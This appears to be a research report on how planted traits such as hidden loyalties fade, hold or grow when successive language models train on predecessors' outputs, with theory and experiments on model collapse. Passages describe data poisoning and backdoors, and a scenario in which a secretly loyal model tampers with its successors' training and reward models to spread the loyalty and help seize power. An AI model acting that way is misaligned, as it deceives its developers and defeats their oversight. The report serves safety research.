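# Whether a planted model trait fades, holds or grows when successive models train on their predecessors' outputs

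## How a trait can pass from one model to the next

Developers of large language models increasingly train new models on text that older models wrote. A language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely each continuation is. A model trained on another model's text can pick up that model's habits, such as a pet phrase or a political slant. Researchers call such a measurable tendency a *trait*. They study it in a *lineage*, a chain of models in which each model after the first trains on data its predecessor produced. Each model in the chain is one *generation*. A *planted trait* is one that somebody deliberately put into the first model of the lineage, the *seed model*. The *base model*, which is the model before the planting, rarely or never shows the trait.

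Hidden loyalties show why this subject matters. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, such as a foreign state or an executive at an AI company, and nobody has told the operators, auditors or users. Suppose a developer has such a model without knowing it. The developer trains a new model on its answers, then trains another on the new model's answers, and continues for ten successors without anyone planting the loyalty again. Does the tenth successor still favour the same actor?

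A developer could get into this position through its training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks data poisoning, at an early or late stage of training, as the main way to subvert a model. It cites a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text into public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 learned from that text, and users could then get past its safety guardrails. The paper also cites Anthropic researchers who needed only 250 malicious documents to install a backdoor, a behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

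A backdoor is much simpler than a loyalty, and Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the situational awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf across many situations. Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into models with public weights, and that black-box audits (tests that see only a model's inputs and outputs) fail to detect them. Both claims can be true if today's loyalties are narrow, biasing some answers towards one party without any broader scheming. A narrow bias is also easier to measure, and therefore easier to track from one model to the next.

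### How model output becomes training data

Training has two broad stages, and both use text generated by models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, the developer shapes the model into an assistant that answers questions and behaves in a certain way.

The least deliberate route is the open web, where text written by earlier models can end up in pretraining data. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center ran a detector over 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for pretraining. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or heavily edited them. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share was over a third.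 The detector misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. It flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which roughly indicates its false positive rate and suggests that most of the 10% were flagged correctly. A model gets little text from its own predecessors this way, though, because the flagged pages come from many companies' models and are mixed with a much larger number of pages by people.

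Developers also commission documents directly for pretraining. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up roughly 40% of the total. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens came from a model rewriting good web pages, for instance in another format. The original page supplies most of the content, so the rewriting model could pass on a trait only through what it stresses, drops or rewords. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also lists synthetic data from other models among the training material.

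Post-training gives a successor a more concentrated dose of its predecessor's outputs. *Supervised finetuning* (SFT) trains a model further to reproduce example answers. The developer shows it a prompt with a finished answer and adjusts the weights to make each token of the answer more likely. After enough examples, the model answers new prompts in the same way. People used to write most of these examples, but models now write many of them. SFT has no way to mark part of an example as unwanted. If a loyal model wrote the answers and 5% of them favour its principal (the party it serves), the successor learns to reproduce that favouritism too.

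*Distillation* transfers the abilities of a large model, the teacher, to a smaller and cheaper one, the student. In its simplest form, it is SFT on many of the teacher's answers. In another form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which passes on more information per example. A teacher that gives a loyal continuation a 10% chance will usually write something else, but the student still learns to match the 10%. Distillation can also extend a lineage from one company to another, since somebody who wants to steal a model can finetune their own on its outputs, as Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*.

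Another part of post-training uses comparisons. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A setting called β controls how heavily training penalises departures from a reference, which is a frozen copy of the model. The model learns from the difference between the two answers. If chosen answers are more flattering than rejected ones, the model moves towards flattery, and the pairs themselves don't limit how far it moves. A predecessor can supply the candidate answers or rank them.

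Ranking is one of several jobs in which a model judges data it did not write. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents at the leading companies now filter pretraining data as well as generate it, and that they supply reward signals, the scores that steer a model during reinforcement learning. A model that filters data can pass on a trait without writing any of the training set, if it lets through texts with the trait more often than texts without it.

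### Measuring whether a trait lasts

The simplest measure is the *expression rate*, *p*, which is the share of a model's outputs, on a fixed set of prompts, that show the trait. If the loyal model slants 400 of its answers to 1,000 questions that touch on the principal's interests, *p* is 40%. The prompts have to stay the same from generation to generation, because a model may slant its answers on trade policy but not on recipes. Experimenters often use a looser measure. Roe and colleagues, for example, had a second model score each answer from 1 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. An average score can rise while the number of affected answers stays the same.

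The *retention factor*, ρ, is the expression rate of one generation divided by that of the generation before. If *p* falls from 40% to 36%, ρ is 0.9. With *p*₀ for the seed model and a constant ρ, the rate after *n* successors is

*p*ₙ = *p*₀ × ρⁿ

A trait *fades* when *p* falls over several generations, *holds* when it stays about level, and *grows* when it rises. These correspond to ρ below, near and above 1. Because ρ enters the formula as a power, small differences in it become large ones down the chain:

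| ρ | Share of the starting rate after 1 successor | After 5 | After 10 | Tenth successor's *p*, if the seed model's was 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 36% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 1.05 | 105% | 128% | 163% | 65% |

The trait loses half its strength in six or seven generations at ρ = 0.9 and in about 69 at ρ = 0.99, which is more generations than any developer currently plans. A trait can't keep growing at a constant ρ, because *p* can't exceed 100%. Starting from 40%, a steady ρ of 1.1 would bring *p* to 100% by the tenth successor, so ρ has to fall back towards 1 by then.

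The table also shows why an experiment with one teacher and one student is weak evidence about many generations. With 1,000 answers per model, a measured rate of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. One generation at ρ = 0.99 lowers the true rate from 40% to 39.6%, which is too small a change to detect with a sample of that size. Even the fall to 36% after ten generations would be borderline. ρ may also differ between a trait at 80% and the same trait at 2%, and it may change whenever the developer changes the recipe. For both reasons, finding out what happens over ten generations more or less requires running ten generations.

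### Restarted and continued training

Even with the route and the number of generations fixed, the result depends heavily on where each generation's weights come from.

In *restarted training*, every generation begins from the same base model, so a successor can learn the trait only from its predecessor's outputs. In *continued training*, each generation begins from its predecessor's weights, so the successor starts with the trait, and training on the new data can strengthen it, leave it unchanged or weaken it.

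Roe and colleagues ran two kinds of training loop. In their main SFT loop, a seed model with a planted trait answers a set of prompts, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on those answers. The new model then answers the prompts, and another fresh copy trains on its answers. In their continued DPO loop, the chosen answers come from the latest model, the rejected ones come from the original model, and training continues from the latest model's weights. The reference model is also updated each generation, so the penalty is for drifting from the previous generation, and the distance from the original can keep increasing. Traits often grew under continued DPO, but the growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model.

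Companies use both regimes. A company that updates a deployed assistant on fresh user feedback is continuing to train the same model. A company that pretrains a new model from scratch is restarting, though less cleanly than in the experiments, because the new base model's training data may include a good deal of its predecessors' text. Results from one regime may therefore not hold in the other. For example, a trait that fades when every generation starts clean may not fade in a product line that is never restarted.

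### Passive inheritance and active tampering

Everything described so far is passive inheritance, in which a model passes on a trait without trying to. The loyal model answers ordinary prompts, some of its answers are biased by that loyalty, and the successor may or may not pick up the bias. This requires no plan, so even a small model can do it without any information that its answers will become training data.

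Tom Davidson describes a different route in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought, the research organisation that published it, calls rough. An attacker (perhaps a foreign state, an employee or a misaligned AI system) poisons the training data of an AI company's model so that the model pursues a hidden goal, such as advancing one person's interests and spreading the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems. AI then automates almost all of the company's research and development. The loyal model, now doing that work, tampers with it so that future models share its loyalty. Eventually all the company's superintelligent systems have this loyalty, and together they seize power.

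Two variants use a password. In one, the loyalty stays inactive until an insider puts the password where running copies of the model will see it, such as in the code base, and those copies pass it to others. In the other, the password only switches off the model's safeguards, and the insider uses the compliant model to plant a loyalty in its successors.

Davidson thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic only once AI is as good at AI research as human experts. Pistillo and colleagues, who describe a similar process as a "misalignment cycle", collect Anthropic's own figures on how much of its work is automated. Its model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company merges, and it led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People there still set the overall direction and make the major go/no-go decisions, but they directly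 check very little of the rest, about 50 transcripts a week out of roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. Models therefore largely have the access that Davidson's scenario requires, though AI research is not yet fully automated. These figures don't show whether any model has both the loyalty and the skill the scenario also requires.

The retention factor applies to passive inheritance but mostly not to tampering. A model that passively inherits a faded loyalty can pass on only the faded version, so losses compound. A model that tampers can write new poisoned data for its successor, or corrupt the reward model that trains it, and the successor may end up more loyal than its predecessor. Investigators can look for signs of tampering in a tamper-proof record of all training data, which Davidson recommends. Passive inheritance leaves nothing irregular in that record, because the developer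 asked for those answers and chose to train on them.

Some cases fall between passive and deliberate transmission. A loyal model that grades training data may give higher marks to texts that favour its principal because it finds them better, as a person might, or it may do so to influence the next model. Nobody could tell which from the grades alone. Passive transmission is the kind that researchers can already test from start to finish, with small models and a known trait. These tests set a lower bound on how well a trait can persist. If a loyalty survives ten rounds of ordinary copying, it can last without any model deliberately passing it on.

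## What repeated copying does when nothing selects for the trait

When each generation trains on the last one's outputs, the expression rate can change even if no grader rewards the loyal model's slanted answers and no filter removes them. A finite batch of outputs may by chance contain more or fewer slanted answers than usual. The new model also brings tendencies from its base model. And the settings developers use to generate text often make common outputs more common.

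### Losing a trait by chance

If a trait appears in 0.1% of a model's outputs and a successor trains on 1,000 of those outputs, the sample will contain one example of the trait on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With 10,000 outputs, the chance drops to about 0.00005. This chance depends on the expected number of examples, which for a hidden loyalty can be much smaller than the size of the training set suggests. If a developer trains on 50,000 answers and 1% of the prompts touch on the principal's interests, only 500 of the answers are relevant.

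If each successor is a perfect copier, showing the trait at exactly the rate in its training sample, a chain that starts at 0.1% has an expected rate of 0.1% after any number of generations. Individual chains drift away from this average. Once a sample contains no example of the trait, the trait cannot return. With 1,000 outputs per generation, this has happened in about 84% of chains after ten generations, and the rate in the other 16% averages about 0.6%. If the copying goes on long enough, every chain ends at either zero or 100%, and the chance of ending at 100% equals the starting rate, here one in a thousand. An experimenter who ran a single chain would therefore very probably see the trait vanish, even though the average rate over thousands of chains would hold roughly steady.

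The effect is small for common traits. If a trait starts at 40% and each generation trains on 1,000 outputs, the rate after ten generations will typically be about 5 percentage points above or below 40%. With 50,000 outputs, the difference will be less than 1 point. The trait will still eventually reach 0% or 100%, but this takes hundreds or thousands of generations.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made this process famous as *model collapse*, the loss of rare content and variety when models train repeatedly on model output. They show that a chain of perfect copiers ends up producing a single output, and that each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data. Rare outputs (the "tails" of the distribution) disappear first. They also prove that when each model fits a bell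 curve to samples from the previous bell curve, the spread shrinks to zero. They name two other sources of error that more data would not fix. The model may be unable to represent the data, as when one bell curve has to fit two humps, and the training procedure may have its own biases.

The researchers also ran a chain of language models, starting with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They finetuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages from that text, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model gave a high probability, along with some text that it would almost never have written. This isn't clean evidence of loss by chance, because the researchers generated the continuations with beam search, which tracks several candidates and keeps the most probable. Rare continuations would mostly be missing from such data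 however large the sample was.

The mathematical result is more secure. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves for bell curves and simple regressions that collapse is certain unless the amount of data grows fast enough with each generation or developers keep the old data. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) constructs unusual families of models that collapse even when developers keep the old data.

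### The pull of the base model

Unlike a perfect copier, a language model has many tendencies of its own. Restarting training from the base model brings these back in every generation, and a few thousand examples don't erase what the base model learned from trillions of tokens. Statisticians call a learner's tendencies before it sees the data its *prior*.

Cognitive scientists worked out how priors affect a chain of learners well before the problem arose with language models. They were studying human languages, which each generation learns from earlier learners, and they called this process *iterated learning*. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) assume that learners follow Bayes' rule. Each learner multiplies the prior probability of every hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results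 to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*. The learner then draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish prove that after enough generations, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals the hypothesis's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner believed.

The proof considers many chains whose current learners hold hypotheses in exactly the proportions of the prior. Each learner produces data, and its successor draws a hypothesis from the posterior given that data. By Bayes' rule, the successors' hypotheses have the same proportions. Standard results about Markov chains (processes in which the next state depends only on the current one) then imply that the chains approach these proportions from any starting point. The exception is a chain with more than one "sink", a hypothesis that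 no later learner ever abandons. Such a chain can get stuck in a sink, so its starting point can affect where it ends up.

Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, illustrate the result with Quenya, one of Tolkien's invented languages. A Quenya speaker teaches it to an English speaker, who teaches it to another English speaker, and so on. Eventually they are teaching each other English. The paper also describes an experiment in which a participant saw 20 points around a downward-sloping line and reproduced them from memory, the next participant did the same with that reproduction, and so on. After nine rounds the points sloped upwards, so the prior had reversed the original pattern rather than just erasing it.

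A small example shows how the theorem works and how little it may tell us about ten generations. Each learner considers two hypotheses, that its predecessor is loyal or that it is neutral, and gives "neutral" a prior of 60%. A loyal model slants 90% of its answers and a neutral one 10%. The seed model is loyal, and each learner sees two of its predecessor's answers. Two slanted answers are strong evidence of loyalty, but one slanted and one unslanted answer are no evidence either way, so the learner relies on its prior. Across all cases, a loyal model gets a neutral successor 13% of the time, and a neutral model gets a loyal successor 9% of the time. At these rates, the share of loyal chains settles at 40%, which is the prior. After ten generations it is 45%, so the starting point has little remaining effect.

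If each learner sees ten answers instead of two, the theorem still gives a long-run share of 40%, but the chain takes much longer to reach it. A loyal model now gets a neutral successor only about 0.13% of the time, and 99% of chains are still loyal after ten generations. Chazelle and Wang prove that the original hypothesis can survive indefinitely, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, if each learner gets slightly more data than the last. The amount only has to grow with the logarithm of the generation number.

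Traits usually come in degrees, so it is more realistic to let the learner estimate a rate than choose between two hypotheses. The standard version is the Beta-binomial model, in which the prior acts like a set of imaginary examples that the learner has already seen. Say the prior is worth *m* examples, of which a share μ show the trait, and the learner sees *N* real examples from a predecessor whose rate is *p*ₙ. If the learner adopts the mean of its posterior, its expected rate is the average of the two sources, weighted by their size:

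*p*ₙ₊₁ = (*m* × μ + *N* × *p*ₙ) / (*m* + *N*)

If the prior is worth 10 examples with a mean of 1%, and there are 90 real examples, the gap between the trait's expected rate and 1% is multiplied by 90/100, or 0.9, in every generation. A trait that starts at 100% has an expected rate of 90.1% after one generation and 1% + 99% × 0.9¹⁰, or about 36%, after ten. The retention factor ρ is close to 0.9 at first, but it rises towards 1 as the rate approaches 1%, where the fading stops.

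How quickly the trait fades depends mainly on the size of the prior relative to the data, which nobody knows for a large language model and a given trait. If the prior counts as much as 10 examples and the successor trains on 9,990, the factor per generation is 0.999, and the trait is still at 99% after ten generations. If the prior counts as much as the data, the factor is 0.5, and almost nothing remains after ten generations. So even if the trait converges to the prior, nearly any amount of it could remain after the number of generations that anyone cares about.

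The Beta-binomial model also connects the pull of the prior to the chance losses described earlier. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, explains Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths's result that a chain of such learners behaves like genetic drift, the random copying of gene variants in a population, with occasional mutation. In the example above, the ten imaginary examples act as mutation. A tenth of what shapes each new model does not come from its predecessor, and 1% of that tenth shows the trait. With no imaginary examples, there is no mutation and the learner is a perfect copier. Blythe cautions that the exact match depends on details such as the form of the prior and how the learner settles on a rate.

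Without mutation, all variants but one eventually die out permanently. Mutation allows a lost trait to return at whatever rate the base model produces it unprompted. That rate may be substantial for flattery, but it is presumably close to zero for loyalty to one obscure official.

### Sharpening

The learners in Griffiths and Kalish's theorem draw a hypothesis at random from the posterior. In 2007, Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths showed that learners who always choose the most likely hypothesis instead can turn a weak prior into a strong tendency. In the example with two answers, such a learner chooses "neutral" every time it sees one slanted and one unslanted answer, rather than 60% of the time. A loyal model therefore gets a neutral successor 19% of the time, while a neutral model gets a loyal successor only 1% of the time. In the long run, 95% of chains are neutral. This figure would be the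 same if the prior for "neutral" were 51% or 98%, because the prior only breaks ties here.

| How the learner chooses | Answers it sees | Chains still loyal after 10 generations | Chains loyal in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, from the posterior | 2 | 45% | 40% |
| At random, from the posterior | 10 | 99% | 40% |
| Always the likeliest | 2 | 15% | 5% |
| Always the likeliest | 10 | 98% | 8% |

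For learners who choose the most likely hypothesis, the long-run result depends on the amount of data as well as the prior, as Griffiths and Kalish also found in general. Finetuning seems closer to this kind of learning than to random choice, since it adjusts the weights to make the training text as probable as possible.

Something similar happens when a model writes text. Developers often generate at a *temperature* *T* below 1, which favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales. With only two possible outputs, one of which has probability *p*, the new probability is

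*p*′ = *p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

At a sampling temperature of 0.7, an output with a probability of 60% appears 64% of the time, and one with a probability of 10% appears 4% of the time. If each successor copies its predecessor's output rates and generates at the same temperature, the 60% output rises to 64%, 70% and 77% over three generations and reaches 92% after five. The 10% output falls to about 1% after two generations and 0.2% after three.

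The 50% dividing line applies only when there are two outputs. In real text many outputs compete, so one can grow from a share below 50%. Suppose a loyal model names its principal's company in 40% of its recommendations and spreads the other 60% evenly over 60 rivals. At a temperature of 0.7, the company's share rises from 40% to 76%, because each rival has only 1%. A loyalty that the model expresses in 40 different ways at 1% each gains no such advantage. Temperature acts on particular tokens rather than on the trait itself, so it amplifies a loyalty expressed as a fixed phrase or a single name much more easily than one expressed as a tone.

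A related setting, *nucleus sampling*, reduces rare outputs more sharply. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probabilities reach at least, say, 95%, and discards the rest. In the two-output case, an output at 4% would disappear immediately.

The pull of the prior and sharpening can work against each other or together. The table below combines the Beta-binomial example (prior mean 1%, factor 0.9) with the two-output temperature formula, and ignores random variation:

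| Starting rate | Temperature | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 90% | 59% | 36% |
| 100% | 0.7 | 90% | 81% | 77% |
| 40% | 1 | 36% | 24% | 15% |
| 40% | 0.7 | 32% | 2% | 0.1% |

The lower temperature helps sustain the trait that starts at 100% and nearly eliminates the one that starts at 40%. Both chains have the same prior and the same amount of data.

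### From Bayesian learners to language models

In 2024, Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They considered self-improvement methods in which a model generates the examples that train its successors, and they treated each round as a step of Bayesian iterated learning. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises the result: repeated rounds amplify the biases in the prior without reversals, provided that the models' learning approximates Bayesian inference. Ren and colleagues report experiments with various language models that support their predictions. However, those experiments used in-context learning, which puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

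Zhu and Griffiths (2024) also used prompts in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They showed GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked how often the coin would land heads. They then simulated ten flips at the rate GPT-4 had given, showed it the new results, and repeated this for 12 steps in each of 100 chains. The chains started at 30%, 50% or 70% heads, and by the end most had rates close to 0% or 100%.

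Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as GPT-4's prior, and it resembles the prior that other researchers found in people. But with a sample of only ten flips, a perfect copier would also drift towards the extremes. Over 12 steps, *p*(1 − *p*), a measure of how far a chain still is from both ends, would fall by about 72% on average. In Zhu and Griffiths' test on cause and effect, the chains settled after seven or eight steps, and the researchers used the resulting prior to predict separate judgments that GPT-4 made. For causes that produce an effect, the prior's typical error was 0.19, against 0.21 for a prior that treats all strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, the errors were 0.27 and 0.26 respectively. These results give decent but not strong support to the idea that the chains reveal something real about GPT-4.

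The theorem is harder to apply to training than to prompts. It requires all learners to have the same prior, which restarted training roughly provides and continued training does not. It also requires them to sample from a posterior, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established when finetuning by gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights) does this. These conditions may not need to hold exactly. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, a 2026 review, describes simulations by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik in which ordinary neural networks taught each other words for quantities over 300 generations of ten networks each. The networks had a slight bias towards words like "at least three", which stay true as more cases are added, over words like "exactly three". The review reports that this weak bias was enough to produce words of the first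 kind from random starting points.

Guo and colleagues tested the theory by finetuning two open language models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, over ten generations of restarted training. Each model wrote 50,000 continuations for the next to train on, using nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.8. The researchers ran every condition five times.

Many of the results fit the theory. Rare sentence constructions lost the most diversity. After ten generations of LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, measured by entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. The regular share of a fixed set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%. Uncommon irregular forms disappeared sooner than common ones. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" lasted until the tenth.

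One measure rose before it fell. Guo and colleagues call it compositional systematicity, which is how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. In LLaMA-2 it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Mistral followed nearly the same path. They argue that copying favours patterns that are easy to learn, which at first makes the language more orderly, but that the text then loses useful distinctions too because nobody needs to understand it. When they kept only the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of whether a reader could recover the content, the measure was 0.48 in the tenth generation. Keeping a random 70% made no difference.

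This rise and fall shows that measuring a planted trait over only a few generations can mislead. The LLaMA-2 figures imply an average retention factor of about 1.05 per generation up to the third and 0.94 after that. Extrapolating from the first three generations would predict 0.65 for the tenth, more than twice the actual value.

Guo and colleagues also started a chain from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. In this chain the measure fell from 0.52 to 0.33, close to the other chain's 0.31, and they take this as a sign that both were converging on the base model's prior. This seems partly right, but the end point also depended on temperature. After ten generations the measure was 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.37 at a temperature of 1. If the prior alone determined the end point, temperature should have changed only how quickly the chains reached it. Either the chains had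 not finished converging or sharpening had shifted the end point, and probably both. The study also tracked general features of language, and a deliberately planted preference may not behave the same way.

### A collapse caused by the random number generator

Some fast changes in a chain come from the software that generates the text. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared two runs of the same small model, StableLM-2-1.6B. The runs differed in one line of code, which set the random seed. In one run, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 within three generations, while in the other it ended at 0.95.

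A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, so that a run can be repeated exactly. vLLM, the program Liu and Han used to generate text, chooses each token by drawing a random number for every token in the vocabulary, dividing each token's probability by its random number, and outputting the token with the highest result. With new random numbers each time, this selects every token exactly as often as its probability specifies. But if a developer uses one seed for a whole batch of prompts, all the prompts get the same random numbers at the same position in the text. A token that happens to get a small number is then chosen in many unrelated answers. If the developer reuses the seed in the next generation, the same tokens are favored again, and by then training has already made them more probable.

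Liu and Han give a formula for this. If a token has probability *p* and its random number is *x*, the share of answers it wins is about exp(−*x*(1 − *p*)/*p*). Suppose *p* is 5% and *x* is a lucky 0.1 (about one draw in ten is that small). The token then appears in 15% of answers. If the next model fully learns that rate and meets the same *x*, the share rises to 57%, and one generation later it reaches 93%. With a new random number each time, the expected share would stay at 5%.

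They ran four versions of the experiment to separate sharing a seed across prompts from reusing it across generations. The numbers are shares of unique four-word sequences at the start and after three generations:

| Same seed for all prompts? | Same seed every generation? | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
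| No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Collapse was fast only when both conditions held. Seven models from five families fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 when every prompt in every generation had the same seed, and all seven stayed at 0.98 or above when every prompt had its own. These runs used restarted training and 2,100 texts per generation. Liu and Han ran a single chain for most of these comparisons, and their models had at most 4 billion parameters, but the differences are far larger than the variation they saw between repeated runs.

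The StableLM-2-1.6B chain acquired what amounts to a planted trait by accident. A string of capitalised words that occurred in none of the prompts appeared in two texts from the first batch, and three generations later it appeared in nearly all the texts. By then the phrase was also in the weights, since the model still produced it in 46% of its texts when Liu and Han gave every prompt its own seed. No grader had favoured the phrase, and the base model had no particular tendency to produce it.

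The same mistake appears in published work. Liu and Han examined the released data of an earlier study of model collapse that sent 64 identical prompts at a time with shared seeds. In one generation of its Gemma-2-27B data, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. They don't claim to know how much this affected the study's conclusions. An experimenter who sees a trait surge within three generations should still check the seeds before looking for a deeper cause, at least if the trait is a particular phrase. Unexpectedly, the fast collapse didn't appear at a temperature of 0.7 in the two models Liu and Han tested, perhaps because a lower temperature makes the output depend less on the random numbers.

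Giving each prompt its own seed did not make the chains fully stable. Five of the eight models changed slowly, which is consistent with theories of gradual error. The other three became incoherent within three generations. Almost all of their four-word sequences were still unique, because nonsense can be varied, so a measure of diversity alone would not have detected the problem.

### What to expect for a foreign trait and a familiar one

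Suppose a model has a loyalty to one particular official that the base model never shows. Under restarted training, copying can make the loyalty grow on average only through sharpening. The prior pulls it towards zero at a speed that depends on how much data the successor sees, and once it is rare, a small sample can lose it altogether. The loyalty lasts longest if the slanted answer is by far the most likely response to the prompts that bring it out, because lower temperatures then make that answer more common. This suggests that a loyalty that shows up on a narrow set of questions, but almost always on those, would outlast one that affects a tenth of all answers. However, a training set may include few of the questions that reveal the narrow loyalty.

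A trait that the base model already leans towards behaves differently. Suppose the base model shows it 60% of the time and the other numbers in the Beta-binomial example stay the same. Over ten generations, a trait that a developer has pushed up to 90% falls to about 70%, and one suppressed to 20% climbs to about 46%. Neither chain crosses 60%, so the prior alone can restore a tendency but can't exaggerate it. At a temperature of 0.7, however, a trait that starts at the base model's own 60% reaches about 94% after ten generations. This growth without selection may account for some of the reported growth in social bias, and it means a trait's growth isn't evidence that anybody planted it.

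Continued training removes much of the difference between foreign and familiar traits. Each model inherits its predecessor's weights as well as its outputs, so the prior moves with the trait and no longer pulls it back. If the trait has rate *p* in both the prior and the data, the average of the two is also *p*, whatever the values of *m* and *N*. The expected ρ before any sharpening is therefore 1 for both kinds of trait.

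An experimenter could tell these effects apart by planting the same trait in two chains of models at different rates, say 90% and 30%, and training every generation from the base model. If the pull of the prior dominates, the gap between the two chains shrinks by roughly the same factor each generation. If sharpening dominates, the gap widens, because the trait stays common in the 90% chain and falls toward zero in the 30% chain. If only chance is at work, repeated runs scatter around both starting rates and the average gap stays the same.

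## Experiments that plant a trait and retrain for many generations

Roe and colleagues at the University of Chicago planted seven traits at several strengths in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and scored over 1,000 models along the resulting chains. Many traits faded, some held, and under one training method several grew. The paper's title uses the word "idempotent", which describes an operation that has no further effect when repeated, such as rounding a number. Strictly, the word fits only the traits that held.

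### Planting and scoring a trait

The seed examples were answers, written by models, that show the trait in a strong form:

| Trait | What a typical seed example contains |
|---|---|
| Bliss | Mystical reassurance for a lonely user, with talk of "the Spiral" and "the Flame" |
| Lucky | A promise that a golden thread will guide a user who is short of time |
| Hopelessness | An apology that a coin flip would give better advice on morning routines |
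| Sycophancy | Lavish praise for a plan to replace all one's books with rocks |
| Misalignment | Advice to put a whole work bonus into a single start-up |
| Misanthropy | A claim that irrational love is why the human species won't survive |
| NVIDIA bear | A warning to stay away from NVIDIA's stock |

Very few examples were enough to plant a trait. For each combination of model and trait, the researchers searched for the smallest number that pushed the seed model's score past 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a 100-point scale. For sycophancy, those numbers were 2, 14, 16, 16 and 18.

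In the main SFT loop, the restarted one, a fresh copy of the original model trains only on its predecessor's answers. The prompts were open-ended requests for advice about work, health and everyday decisions. Each new model also answered the same 12 test questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. To get a steadier number, Roe and colleagues averaged the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gave a 40% probability to a score of 75, 30% to 80 and 20% to 70, the answer got 75.6.

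They counted a run as growth, which they call amplification, if the fourth successor or any later one scored at least 15 points above the seed model. They chose that threshold so that noise in the judging wouldn't count as growth, but it isn't very high for a test with 12 questions. If the scores on two questions go from 1 to 100 and the rest don't change, the average rises by 16.5 points. A run also qualifies even if only one of those generations scores that high. A seed model that scores above 85 is too close to the maximum to rise 15 points, so a trait planted at nearly full strength can only be counted as holding or fading.

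### What happened under supervised finetuning

With enough data, a trait could last for many generations. When each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 of its predecessor's answers, the bliss score in Qwen3-4B stayed roughly level. In a longer test, bliss persisted for at least 20 generations if the seed model had trained on enough examples. Even a drop in score from 80 to 65 over 20 generations would imply a retention factor of 0.99 per generation.

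The theory of priors predicts that larger samples preserve more of the trait. If the base model's tendencies count as much as 10 examples, a successor trained on 30 answers keeps 75% of the trait's excess over the base rate, one trained on 250 keeps 96%, and one trained on 1,000 keeps 99%. The 10 is made up, but the bliss runs show a similar pattern, and the long run suggests that the base model's tendencies pulled this trait only weakly toward the base rate.

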